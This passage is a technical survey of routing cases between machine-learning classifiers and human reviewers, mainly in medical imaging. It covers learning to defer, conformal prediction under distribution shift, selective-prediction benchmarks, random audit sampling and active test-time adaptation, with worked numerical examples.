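The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show how often real doctors and models fit this pattern. Peng and colleagues also describe ways around it. One is to combine agents whose errors are independent, which is why a majority vote of independent jurors can beat each juror. But a doctor and a model who look at the same scan may well make the same mistakes. Another is to let one agent decide by default and the other override it only when certain, so that the second agent in effect catches obvious blunders. Even a calibrated confidence of 0.95 is not certain enough for this. The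 most general way is to learn from data how the two behave together.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer does this by training a router, and often the classifier too, on cases for which the developer has the input *x*, the correct label *y* and the person's answer *m*. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define a joint loss for a classifier *f* and a router *r*, where *r*(*x*) is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if it stays with the classifier. In its simplest form, the joint loss is the average over cases of

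[*f*(*x*) ≠ *y*] × [*r*(*x*) = 0] + [*m* ≠ *y*] × [*r*(*x*) = 1],

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. The loss counts the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on the cases she receives. It is lowest if the router defers whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. A developer can add the cost of the query to the second term.

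Training cannot minimize this loss directly. A network learns by making small changes to its parameters in whichever direction reduces the loss. But a small change usually alters no answer or routing decision, so the loss stays the same and there is no direction to follow. When a change does flip a decision, the loss jumps.

Developers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the real one. A surrogate is consistent if minimizing it perfectly, with no limit on what the network can represent, would also give the decisions that minimize the real loss. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more label. Softmax then produces a positive number *s* for every label and for "defer", and the loss on one case is

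−log *s*(*y*) − [*m* = *y*] × log *s*(defer).

The first term rewards a high output for the correct label. The second rewards a high output for "defer", but only on cases the person got right.

Suppose that for a certain kind of image the true chances of the two labels are 70% and 30%, and the person is right 80% of the time. The surrogate loss is lowest when the outputs for the two labels and "defer" are in the proportions 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.8. Dividing each by their sum, 1.8, gives 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44. "Defer" is the largest, so the case goes to the person. This is correct because the person is right 80% of the time, while choosing the likelier label would be right only 70% of the time. If the person were right only 60% of the time, the outputs would be 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the classifier would label the image itself.

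Training the classifier and the router together also lets the classifier specialize. Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which the data contain two groups, the person labels the larger one perfectly, and the classifier can only separate labels with a straight line. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and will probably separate the labels in neither. With joint training, the router can send the larger group to the person while the classifier learns the smaller one well.

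Consistency is an idealized guarantee, so a router trained on only a few thousand cases may still perform poorly. The guarantee also does not cover changes in the inputs or the staff. For example, a router that has learned one doctor's weaknesses may be wrong about her replacement's.

In the two-stage form, the classifier stays fixed and only the router learns. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tests this form on real radiologists' readings of chest X-rays. It points out that medical models are often large or proprietary, so a hospital may be unable or forbidden to change them. One loss for this form rewards the router for keeping a case that the classifier gets right and for sending a case to a reader when deferral carries a small penalty. A hospital can add such a router to a model it has bought, but it cannot train the model to concentrate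 on the cases its staff find hard.

### More experts, worse training

With several people to choose from, the router must also decide whom to ask. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a person can make the trained system worse. This can't happen to the best possible system, because it can ignore anyone who does not help.

This happens because the usual surrogate adds a term for every expert who answered correctly. In the example above, with one expert who is right 80% of the time, the outputs for the two labels were 0.39 and 0.17. With 20 such experts, the sum is 0.7 + 0.3 + 20 × 0.8 = 17, and the two outputs shrink to 0.04 and 0.02. The correct label still has the higher output, but by so little that the classifier has trouble learning which label is correct.

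In one experiment on the ImageNet photograph collection, Liu and colleagues simulated experts who each knew five kinds of dog especially well, so that every new expert added knowledge. With a standard surrogate, the whole system's error rate rose from 42.74% with 4 experts to 48.00% with 20. Their remedy counts only one expert per training case, the one the network currently rates highest among those who answered correctly, so the sum can never exceed 2. With this change, the error rate fell slightly as experts were added, from 42.10% to 41.32%.

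Another experiment used Chaoyang, a dataset with labels from real people. The standard surrogate's error rate rose from 1.32% with two experts to 3.35% with eight. With the remedy, the rate still rose, but only from 1.22% to 2.04%. It fell, from 1.46% to 1.02%, only when the remedy was combined with another standard surrogate, which scores each label separately.

### The conformal guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the model's single answer with a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It works with any classifier, even if its confidence scores are poor. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls split conformal prediction one of the most common versions.

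A hospital first sets aside a calibration set of labelled cases that the developer did not use for training. For each case, it measures how badly the right label fits the model's output, for example as one minus the probability the model gave that label. With 99 calibration cases and a target of including the right label 90% of the time, it uses the 90th smallest of these misfits as a cut-off. For a new patient, the prediction set contains every label whose misfit is no larger than the cut-off. An easy case might get the set "benign" and a hard one "benign or malignant".

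The guarantee depends on the new case being exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that all orderings of the 100 cases are equally likely. If the misfits are ranked from smallest to largest, the misfit of the new case's right label is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is among the 90 smallest with a probability of at least 90%, and whenever it is, the set contains the right label. The literature calls this probability "coverage", which is different from the share of cases that a model answers.

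If a router uses the model's answer when the prediction set contains one label and asks a person otherwise, the 90% coverage guarantee does not carry over to the cases left to the model. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients get a set with one label and 200 get a set with both possible labels. The 200 larger sets are certain to contain the right answer, so all 100 of the permitted misses can fall among the other 800, giving an error rate of 12.5% on those cases instead of 10%.

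*Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that the guarantee does not extend to subgroups either. If the sets contain the right label for 45% of a minority that makes up a tenth of patients, and for 95% of the rest, the average is still 90%.

A shift in the data breaks exchangeability, even if the images themselves stay the same. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that the guarantee held on familiar test data but failed when the researchers resampled the same data to change how common each class was. The prediction sets had contained the right label less often for some classes than for others, so changing the mix of classes changed the average coverage. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a more severe failure on data from another hospital, where the sets contained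 the right answer only 22% to 25% of the time, against a target of 90%.

Fresh calibration cases from the new hospital would restore the guarantee, but people have to label them. The kidney disease study recommends watching for a fall in coverage as a warning that the data have shifted. Measuring coverage also takes labels, because checking whether a prediction set contains the right answer requires knowing that answer.

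### Asking for help to avoid catastrophe

Some theoretical work allows the inputs to change. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a system that acts over many rounds, where a single mistake may be irreparable. In each round the system sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what she would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, but the system never observes this probability. Multiplying the probabilities for the actions taken gives the chance of getting through all the rounds safely.

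This standard is demanding because the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round multiply. If each action is 99.9% safe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds is only 37%. Plaut and colleagues want the system's chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's as the number of rounds grows, while the share of rounds in which it asks for help falls towards zero.

The first theorem shows that this is impossible in general. For any system that asks less and less often, there are situations in which the mentor is safe but the system is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections and sets the right action in each one independently, so an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. If there are many more sections than queries, the system must guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries a small risk,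 and these risks add up until a catastrophe is almost certain.

The second theorem shows that success is possible under extra assumptions. The mentor's way of choosing actions must stay fixed and belong to a class of policies that the system knows in advance. This class must be simple enough to learn, which means it must have a finite VC dimension or a finite Littlestone dimension. A finite VC dimension, the weaker condition, limits the number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible combination of actions, and it suffices only if the inputs are not too concentrated. A finite Littlestone dimension is a stricter condition, but it suffices for any sequence of inputs. Finally, if the system copies what the mentor would do on another input, the added risk must be at most a constant times the distance between the two inputs.

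The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and reduces it when the policy disagrees with the mentor. In most rounds, it picks a policy according to these weights. If the mentor has already taken the action that policy proposes on a sufficiently similar input, the algorithm takes it too. Otherwise, it asks the mentor what to do. It also asks in some rounds chosen at random. The algorithm makes few mistakes because it learns from the answers, and those mistakes are small because it asks about unfamiliar inputs.

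This is close to the novelty-based routers described earlier, and it shows what they need to be safe. The inputs may shift, but the right action for a given input must stay the same, a condition that fails if doctors change how they define a disease. The distance measure must also reflect risk, which it would not do for the skin photographs that the network misclassified even though their internal representations looked ordinary.

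The theorem also has limited practical use. If each input consists of *k* numbers and there are *T* rounds, the upper bound on the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to *T* raised to the power (4*k* + 1)/(4*k* + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a million rounds is 100,000 queries when *k* is 1 and about 720,000 when *k* is 10. A medical image consists of many thousands of numbers, so its bound would be close to one query per round. A real system might need far fewer queries, but a hospital can't use the theorem to estimate how many.

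The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so if she is unsafe, the system is too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that lack a nearly always safe mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to settings where an action can permanently change the situations that follow.

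### Random checks

A hospital cannot use any of these methods to find out how often its model is wrong today. The easiest estimate is the model's average confidence, which requires no human work. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) explains that this estimate tends to be too optimistic because deep networks are overconfident. The paper's tool, MOVAL, adjusts the confidence scores separately for each class until they match the model's accuracy on labelled data from the original source. On real-world classification tasks, it reduced the error of such estimates by 43% compared with earlier methods. It still relies on the adjustment remaining right after the data shift, and only new labels can confirm that.

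Random checks avoid this assumption. Suppose a reviewer checks *n* randomly chosen predictions and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *e*, the probability of finding none is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of *e* at which this probability falls to 5%. This limit is about 3/*n*, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e* when *e* is small.

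If 100 checks find no errors, the hospital can be fairly sure that the error rate is below 3%. With 500 error-free checks, that limit falls to 0.6%, and getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single error among 100 checks raises the limit from 3% to about 4.7%.

The limit applies only to the cases from which the reviewer drew her sample. If 10 of her 100 checks came from one ward, the limit for that ward is 26%. Checks made before a software upgrade don't measure the model's accuracy after it. The limit also depends on how reliably the reviewer recognizes errors. If she notices only 90% of them, the limit after 100 clean checks is 3.3%.

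Checks chosen by confidence cannot be used in this way, because errors are more common among them than in the data as a whole. Weighting each checked case by one divided by its chance of being chosen corrects for this. Suppose the reviewer in the invented hospital described earlier checks all of the 1,000 least confident images, plus a random 100 of the other 9,000. Each image in the first group counts once, and each checked image in the second counts 90 times.

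| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 1,000 least confident | 250 | 225 |
| Errors among a random 100 of the rest | about 3 | about 14 |
| Share of errors in all 1,100 checks | 23% | 22% |
| Estimated error rate after weighting | 5.2% | 14.9% |
| True error rate | 5% | 15% |

The weighted estimates show that the model's error rate roughly tripled after the shift. The post-shift estimate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, nearly all of it from the 100 random checks, so more random checks would make it more precise.

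The extra 100 checks are essential because weighting works only if every image had some known chance of being chosen. If the reviewer sees only the least confident tenth, no weighting can make those images represent the other 9,000.

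## Benchmarks of whether a model signals its own errors

A router can find a model's errors only if it can compute a signal that tends to differ between right and wrong answers. Researchers test such signals on cases with known labels. They rank the model's answers from most to least trustworthy according to the signal, then check how many of the errors fall near the bottom. Even simple signals do well on data that resemble the training data. Signals do much worse when the data differ from the training data, though some common measures exaggerate the decline.

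### Computing the signals

The simplest signal is the highest class probability, which is the usual confidence score. Entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p* summed over the labels, uses all the probabilities. It is zero when one label has all the probability and largest when all labels are equally likely. Suppose a model gives one photograph probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 for three skin conditions, and another 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Both have the same highest probability, but the entropy is 0.67 for the first and 0.95 for the second, so a router that uses entropy would query the second first. With only two labels, entropy and the highest probability always rank predictions by uncertainty in the same order.

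Measuring disagreement requires more than one prediction, so in an ensemble the developer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree on familiar inputs and may differ on others, where the training data did not determine the answer. If five networks give a mole probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 of being benign, the average is 0.55 and the case goes to a person. The first network alone would have classified the mole as benign with high confidence, and no person would have reviewed it. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation because it uses one network, running it several times with a different random part switched off each time.

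Vision-language models classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each disease, so rewording the descriptions can also make a model's predictions disagree. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (Akhtar and Tanveer, 2026) uses several wordings and measures how far the resulting probabilities diverge.

To detect unusual inputs, Akhtar and Tanveer measure an image's median distance to the nearest reference images. Other detectors estimate how densely the training images fill each region of the representation space and flag inputs in sparse regions.

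### The risk-coverage curve

To draw a risk-coverage curve, a researcher accepts the ranked answers one at a time, starting with the most trustworthy, and plots the error rate among the accepted answers at each level of coverage. Suppose a model gives four answers and the one ranked third is wrong. The error rates are 0, 0, 33% and 25%, and their average, 0.146, is the area under the curve. A perfect selector would rank the wrong answer last, giving rates of 0, 0, 0 and 25% and an area of 0.063. The difference, 0.083, is the excess area. Researchers often report it because the plain area is also lower for a model that makes fewer errors.

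Excess area still depends on accuracy. Ranking a large collection of answers at random gives an excess area of −*a* ln *a*, where *a* is the model's accuracy. This is about 0.09 at 91% accuracy, 0.15 at 84% and 0.37 at 34%. When a shift makes a model less accurate, the excess area can rise even if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before. Comparing the excess area with its value for random ranking helps to distinguish a drop in accuracy from a worse separation of right and wrong answers.

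### What makes up the gap

Rabanser and Papernot study the gap between a real selector and a perfect one at each level of coverage. Averaged over all levels, this gap equals the excess area. They prove that, with high probability, the gap measured on a test set is no larger than the sum of five terms:

gap ≤ label noise + model limits + ranking error + sampling error + remainder.

Label noise comes from cases where the input does not determine the right answer, such as a photograph too blurred for anyone to diagnose. Model limits are the errors of a network too simple for the task. Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases. It equals the model's average chance of being right on the best possible selection minus its average chance on the selection it made. Sampling error shrinks as the test set grows. The remainder covers incomplete training and distribution shift.

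The sum is an upper limit, and the terms overlap. For example, a larger network can reduce both the model's limits and its ranking error, so not every part of a gap can be assigned to one cause. Still, the formula helps explain why some gaps are large. Rabanser and Papernot gave a multiple-choice knowledge test to a small language model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. Its excess area was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest.

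They also report that the 12-billion-parameter version had a smaller excess area on the whole test than the smaller model (0.082 versus 0.107) and higher accuracy (74.5% versus 59.6%). Random order would give an excess area of about 0.22 for the larger model and 0.31 for the smaller, so ordering by confidence removed a little under two thirds of it in both. The larger model made fewer errors but was hardly better at ranking them.

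Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, does little to reduce ranking error. It divides all of a model's raw scores by one number, *T*, before softmax turns them into probabilities. Developers choose *T* using a labelled sample, and a value above 1 lowers every confidence score. When there are only two labels, the scaling cannot change which of two cases has the higher confidence.

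With three or more labels, temperature scaling can change which of two cases has the higher confidence. In an example by Rabanser and Papernot, one case has raw scores of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. When *T* rises from 1 to 3, the first case's confidence falls from 0.576 to 0.411 and the second's from 0.512 to 0.428, so the second now ranks higher. Such a swap needs an unusual combination of scores, however. In tests of three networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. It can therefore help a hospital that applies the cost rule, but it will hardly change which cases fill a fixed query budget.

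Rabanser and Papernot also tested selection on Camelyon17, a cancer detection dataset in which the test images come from a different hospital than the training images. The gap widened, as it did when they added increasingly severe blur, noise and other disturbances to ordinary photographs. They conclude that models become confidently wrong on shifted data. The extra errors alone should widen the gap somewhat, but either way, the model is less accurate on the cases left to it than the hospital would expect from its tests on familiar slides.

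### Satellite images under cloud

*Beyond Accuracy* measures how the benefit of dropping low-confidence predictions changes as images degrade. It tests 16 pretrained networks, each with a simple classifier on top, on four collections of aerial and satellite images, both clean and with artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur added at five levels of severity. On clean images, dropping the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on the rest. This gain fell towards zero as the disturbances grew, and for a few networks it became slightly negative.

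The result is less damning than it sounds because average accuracy at the highest cloud level was only 15%. Even a perfect selector that dropped a tenth of the images could raise it only to 16.7%, since most of the remaining answers would still be wrong. In the table, the researchers measured the accuracy and the excess area by confidence. The other two columns are approximations derived from the average accuracy.

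| Images | Average accuracy | Largest possible gain from dropping 10% | Excess area, by confidence | Excess area, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 9.3 points | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | 3.8 points | 0.187 | 0.37 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | 1.7 points | 0.201 | 0.28 |
| Motion blur, level 5 | 47% | 5.2 points | 0.148 | 0.35 |

Confidence removed about three quarters of the excess area on clean images, about half at cloud level 3 and less than a third at level 5, so it became less useful but still helped. The small fixed budget failed completely. When most answers are wrong, asking a person to check a tenth of them leaves most of the errors uncorrected, and it would be better to stop using the model. A person might not help either, since at level 5 the cloud covers the whole image.

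The networks made many confident errors. Averaged over the disturbances, 9.9% of images produced both a large change in the internal representation and a wrong answer with confidence above 0.9. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images did not help. For networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, the average difference between confidence and accuracy at cloud level 3 was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Tests on clean images were also a poor guide to choosing a network, because the calibration ranking of the 16 networks at that cloud level was almost unrelated to their ranking on clean images.

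### A 95% target on retinal photographs

A hospital is more likely to encounter a moderate shift, such as a different camera. In *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026) trained three networks to sort retinal photographs from two eye hospitals in Bangladesh into nine diagnoses, and averaged the networks' probabilities. They chose a confidence threshold that gave 95% accuracy on a local validation set, then kept it fixed for a local test set and two public collections from elsewhere, JSIEC and RFMiD.

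| | Local test | JSIEC | RFMiD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all photographs | 90.9% | 77.3% | 57.5% |
| Coverage at the fixed threshold | 88% | 67% | 59% |
| Accuracy on the answers kept | 94.7% | 85.0% | 66.5% |
| Share of all errors withheld (calculated) | 49% | 56% | 53% |
| Largest coverage with 90% accuracy | 100% | 52% | 14% |

The threshold nearly met its target on local photographs but missed it badly on those from elsewhere. On RFMiD, a third of the answers it accepted without human review were wrong. The model's confidence did respond to the shift, as the share of photographs that a person would have to read rose from 12% locally to 33% on JSIEC and 41% on RFMiD. With these extra queries, the threshold still withheld about half of the errors, but the model made far more errors, so far more went unreviewed.

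The queries also became less efficient. Choosing 12% of the local photographs at random would find about 12% of the errors, so selection by confidence found four times as many. On RFMiD, it found only 1.3 times as many as random selection would. Raising the threshold would not have been practical there, because the model could have answered only 14% of the cases at 90% accuracy.

Many of the errors on RFMiD were healthy eyes labelled as glaucoma. When the researchers restricted the choice to glaucoma, healthy or myopia, the ensemble made this error on 56.2% of the healthy eyes, averaged over three training runs. Sourav and colleagues had already scored both outside collections while developing their system, so these were not untouched tests, but that is more likely to have inflated the results than lowered them.

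### Which patients a triage system releases

Good averages can also hide which patients' cases go unreviewed. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined this in a system that used conformal prediction to decide which lung cancer patients needed review. The model predicted whether a patient would die within two years. If the prediction set contained only "survives", the system released the patient without review. It sent all other patients to a person, marked as urgent or uncertain.

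The researchers trained the model on one group of patients and applied it to 123 patients from another, where the death rate was lower, with 28 patients (22.8%) dying within two years. They corrected the model's scores for the lower death rate by shifting them all in the same direction, and set the system to include the right outcome 90% of the time. They repeated the test on 200 random divisions of the patients.

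| Rule, using the model based on clinical data | Patients sent to a person | Share of patients who died that the system released |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, uncorrected scores | 100% | 0% |
| One threshold, corrected scores | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Separate thresholds for each outcome | 95.6% | 1.7% |

With one threshold, the correction cut the workload by more than half, and the prediction sets contained the right outcome 91.0% of the time, compared with 91.7% before. But the system now released 39% of the patients who died, and a hospital that tracked only workload and average coverage would have approved the change. Survivors made up most of the sample, so they largely determined the threshold, and the permitted misses could fall on the patients who died. With a death rate of 22.8%, a 90% coverage guarantee ensures that the sets include "dies" for only 56% of the patients who die.

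Separate thresholds protected these patients mainly by sending nearly everyone to a person. A 90% threshold for deaths requires at least nine deaths in the calibration sample, but samples of 31 patients contained seven on average. With fewer than nine, every prediction set has to include "dies", so the system cannot release any patient. Samples of 61 patients almost always contained enough deaths, but the system still sent 85% of patients to a person.

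The exact percentages are uncertain because all 200 tests reused the same 123 patients. The correction was also not always the cause of the errors. A second model, based on features of the scans, released about 41% of the patients who died, whether or not the correction was applied.

Akhtar and Tanveer found a similar problem with skin diseases. They calibrated a vision-language model on one collection of photographs and tested it on another. One conformal method's prediction sets contained the right diagnosis 96.4% of the time overall but only 77.0% of the time for actinic keratosis, a rough patch of sun-damaged skin. Their own method raised that figure to 97.0%, but its sets contained an average of 6.3 of the seven possible diagnoses, up from about 6, which gives a dermatologist little help. It also deferred another 20% of the photographs.

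### Unusual images are not always misclassified

*Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection in Fetal Ultrasound* (Wong, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether detectors of unusual inputs are better suited to a shift than confidence. It used a classifier that names the part of the fetus in an ultrasound image (abdomen, brain, thigh bone or thorax). The study combined eight ways of measuring uncertainty with four training tasks: naming the body part, identifying the scanner, identifying the image format and identifying the mother's weight group. Five training runs for each combination produced 160 models.

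Models trained to identify the scanner were generally the best at recognizing images from other sites, including those from less advanced scanners in Africa. But they did worse than models trained to identify body parts when used to decide which body-part labels to withhold.

Grainy texture shows that an image came from another machine, but the classifier may still recognize a brain in it. The researchers recommend judging a monitoring system by how well it detects a shift, and a referral system by the accuracy of the answers it keeps. They tested recognition of body parts rather than diagnoses, but the distinction should apply wherever a model can classify some unfamiliar images correctly.

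### General-purpose models that answer or decline

A general-purpose language model can also decline to answer a question. A useful measure of this is its guessing rate, which is how often it guesses, instead of declining, on questions it cannot answer correctly.

Suppose two models can each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first guesses on half of the other 400 and gets those 200 wrong, so 25% of its answers are wrong. The second guesses on only 5% of them and gets 20 wrong, or about 3% of its answers. If a router sent a question to a person only when the model declined to answer, half of the questions the first model cannot answer would go unchecked.

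A low guessing rate has to be read together with the number of correct answers, because a model that declined every question would score 0%.

A router can also compute a confidence score for a language model's answer. In the Gemma tests, Rabanser and Papernot used multiple-choice questions and took the highest probability for the first token of the answer as the score. Averaging five separately fine-tuned copies of the smaller model improved the ordering of its answers, while temperature scaling did not change the gap. They left free-form answers for later work, noting that researchers have not agreed on how to combine the probabilities of a sequence of words into one score.

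### What improves selection

Ensembles have performed best on familiar data. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on CIFAR-100, averaging five networks reduced the gap more than any other method tested. In the retinal study, the three-network ensemble had an excess area of 0.015 on the local test, compared with 0.023 for the best single network. The relative advantage was much smaller on JSIEC (0.068 compared with 0.072) and RFMiD (0.166 compared with 0.172). Averaging does not remove mistakes that all the networks learned from the same photographs.

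Adding a second model that processes the image differently can help more. Sourav and colleagues added a network that concentrates on the optic disc, where signs of glaucoma appear. The excess area on RFMiD fell from 0.166 to 0.114, and the share of cases the system could answer with 90% accuracy rose from 14% to 31%. On JSIEC, that share rose from 52% to 62%. The excess area on the local test did not improve, so a hospital that tested only on its own images would have seen no reason to add the network. These figures come from one of three training runs, the one with the largest accuracy gain on RFMiD. In another run, the extra network slightly reduced accuracy on RFMiD.

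Developers can also train for a better ordering. Self-adaptive training, which revises the labels of uncertain examples as the network learns, reduced the gap slightly on CIFAR-100. Another option is to train a small second network to predict whether the first will be wrong. Rabanser and Papernot found that such a network predicted errors better than ordinary confidence did on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars, but added little on an easier dataset. They ran these comparisons on data similar to the training data, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain if the data shifted.

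Shift alarms can raise the query rate when the inputs change. Akhtar and Tanveer's system includes an alarm that defers any image too unlike the reference images, with a threshold meant to defer about 5% of familiar ones. They calibrated it on close-up images taken through a dermatoscope, then tested it with four vision-language models on a collection of clinical photographs. It deferred 83% of the photographs with BiomedCLIP but only 0.9% with OpenAI's CLIP, which shows that an alarm that depends on a model's internal representation can miss an obvious change.

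In these tests, the alarm also had little effect on the cases that remained. The prediction sets' average coverage was 99.4% with the alarm and 99.5% without it, though most of the sets were so large that there was little room for improvement. Some alarms don't require a representation. In Aberdeen, the image files identified the new software version, so a simple check could have prompted the hospital to review more cases after each upgrade.

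Checking a reserved random sample of answers can reveal changes that alarms and confidence scores miss. None of these benchmarks tested this, but their error rates can be used to estimate how well it would work. Suppose a hospital checks 100 random answers from those its router lets through, and investigates if at least ten are wrong. If the true error rate is still 5%, the chance of a needless investigation is about 3%. At the 15% error rate on JSIEC, the chance of an investigation is about 94%, and at the 33.5% rate on RFMiD, an investigation is almost certain. The check would not identify wrong answers outside the sample, but it would give the hospital a reason to lower the model's coverage or stop using the model.

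## Experiments that feed human answers back into the model

A hospital that finds too many errors in its model may prefer to repair it rather than stop using it. Ordinary retraining takes many labelled cases and a new round of testing. Active test-time adaptation aims to be faster by updating the model while it is in use, with people labelling only a few of the cases it receives. In the main experiments, which use photographs and drawings of everyday things, a few labels usually help, but often by less than the headline comparisons suggest. In the same experiments, labels that arrive late can make the model worse than it was before.

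### Adapting without labels

Most of these methods build on test-time adaptation without labels, particularly a 2021 method called Tent. The model receives a batch of unlabelled images, often 64, and predicts a label for each. The system computes the entropy of these predictions and adjusts some of the model's parameters to reduce it, usually only those in the normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. The updated model then processes the next batch.

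Suppose a model gives a mole a 60% chance of being benign and a 40% chance of being malignant. The entropy of this prediction is 0.67. An update that moves the probabilities to 70% and 30% lowers it to 0.61. Lowering the entropy like this favours the label that already has the higher probability. The updates help the model adjust to changes such as a blurrier camera if most of those labels are right. But if this mole is malignant, the update has strengthened a mistake, and the model uses the altered parameters on the next batch too.

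In *Active Test-Time Adaptation*, Gui, Li and Ji (2024) showed that this can greatly reduce accuracy. They trained a network on photographs of seven kinds of subject, then gave it paintings, cartoons and finally sketches of the same subjects. Its accuracy on the sketches was 42.9% without adaptation, 54.6% when only the normalization statistics were recomputed on each new batch, and 20.2% with Tent at ten updates per batch. Tent also reduced the network's accuracy on photographs, its original task, from 99.7% to 62.6%.

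### What a few labels add

In active test-time adaptation, a person labels one or a few images from a batch, and the system reduces a weighted sum of two losses:

*a* × (average of −ln *p*(*y*) over the labelled images) + *b* × (average entropy over the unlabelled images).

Here *p*(*y*) is the probability the model gave to the correct label. If the person says the mole is malignant, its labelled loss is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. Moving the prediction to 70% benign would raise that loss by 0.29 and lower the entropy by only 0.06. With equal weights, the labelled loss therefore outweighs the entropy, and the update moves the parameters back toward the correct label.

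A few answers don't guarantee stability, however. In *Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback*, Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2025) tested Tent on small photographs in 100 classes, altered by 15 kinds of disturbance in turn. Tent received right-or-wrong answers on three random predictions per batch of 64, but its accuracy still fell from 49.7% on the first kind to 2.6% on the last. The unadapted network averaged 33.2%.

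Gui and colleagues analysed the trade-off mathematically for yes-or-no tasks. They show that the extra error on the new data, compared with the best model of the same type, is probably no more than

*wA* + *B*√(*w*²/*λ* + (1 − *w*)²/(1 − *λ*)).

In this formula, *λ* is the share of training examples that come from the old data, and *w* is the weight they get in training. *A* measures how much the old and new data differ, and *B* shrinks as the number of examples grows. Suppose *λ* is 0.9, *A* is 0.3 and *B* is 0.2. The limit is 0.45 with a weight of 0.75 on the old data, compared with 0.50 when training uses old data alone. With a weight of 0.2, it rises to 0.57 because training then relies too heavily on a few new labels. Gui and colleagues prove that adding new labels can always lower the limit if the weight is right. A lower limit makes an improvement plausible, but the actual error can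 still rise while staying under it.

### Which cases to ask about

Gui and colleagues' own method, SimATTA, combines new labels with a substitute for the old data, which is often unavailable once a model is in use. The substitute is a set of images on which the original model has low entropy, labeled with that model's answers. The system groups the high-entropy images by similarity and asks a person to label the most central image of each new group, so that the labels don't all go to near-duplicates. With fewer than 300 labels, accuracy reached 75.4% on the sketches and stayed at 98.8% on the original photographs.

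*Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Wang and Ding, 2025) argues that the most uncertain images are too hard for a model to learn from in a single update. Its method, EATTA, requests one label per batch. It adds slight random noise to each image's internal representation and picks the image for which the probability of the predicted label changes most. It also prioritizes classes that have not come up in recent requests.

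A surprising label changes the parameters much more than dozens of confident predictions do, so EATTA also balances the label loss and the entropy loss. If the label loss has a gradient of size 9 and the entropy loss has a gradient of size 1, their weights are 0.2 and 1.8, so each weighted gradient has size 1.8.

Wang and Ding compared ways of choosing which image to have labeled on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with added noise, blur and other disturbances. With one label per batch, the error rate was 61.6% when the system asked about the image with the highest entropy, 54.7% when it chose at random and 53.8% with EATTA's choice. Selecting by entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is a good way to find errors on familiar data, but here it was worse than random choice for teaching the model, and it beat random choice on only one of three other collections. Balancing the losses alone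 reduced the error from 59.6% to 55.6%, more than the choice of image alone, which reduced it to 58.6%.

Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *CPATTA*, go back to asking about uncertain images but measure uncertainty with conformal scores. They set the cut-off using a small labelled set of familiar images, 350 in the test that starts with photographs and ends with sketches. A person labels the images that are least certain under the current model, while those that are most certain under the original model keep the model's own labels. When the inputs change, a detector temporarily raises the number of questions.

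In that test, 65.9% of CPATTA's questions were about wrong predictions, compared with 53.7% for EATTA and 47.6% for SimATTA, so more of its labels could also correct the prediction being asked about. But the conformal guarantee fails under distribution shift, so CPATTA keeps adjusting its cut-off by checking how often the prediction set contains the model's own answer, a check that counts confident errors as successes.

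CPATTA's advantage in accuracy is harder to judge. Shi and colleagues report that CPATTA scored 73.1%, 70.0% and 79.5% on paintings, cartoons and sketches, while SimATTA scored 72.6%, 49.4% and 72.5% when they ran it themselves. But Gui and colleagues had reported 76.9%, 70.9% and 75.4% for SimATTA on the same sequence with a similar budget. By those figures, both methods average about 74%.

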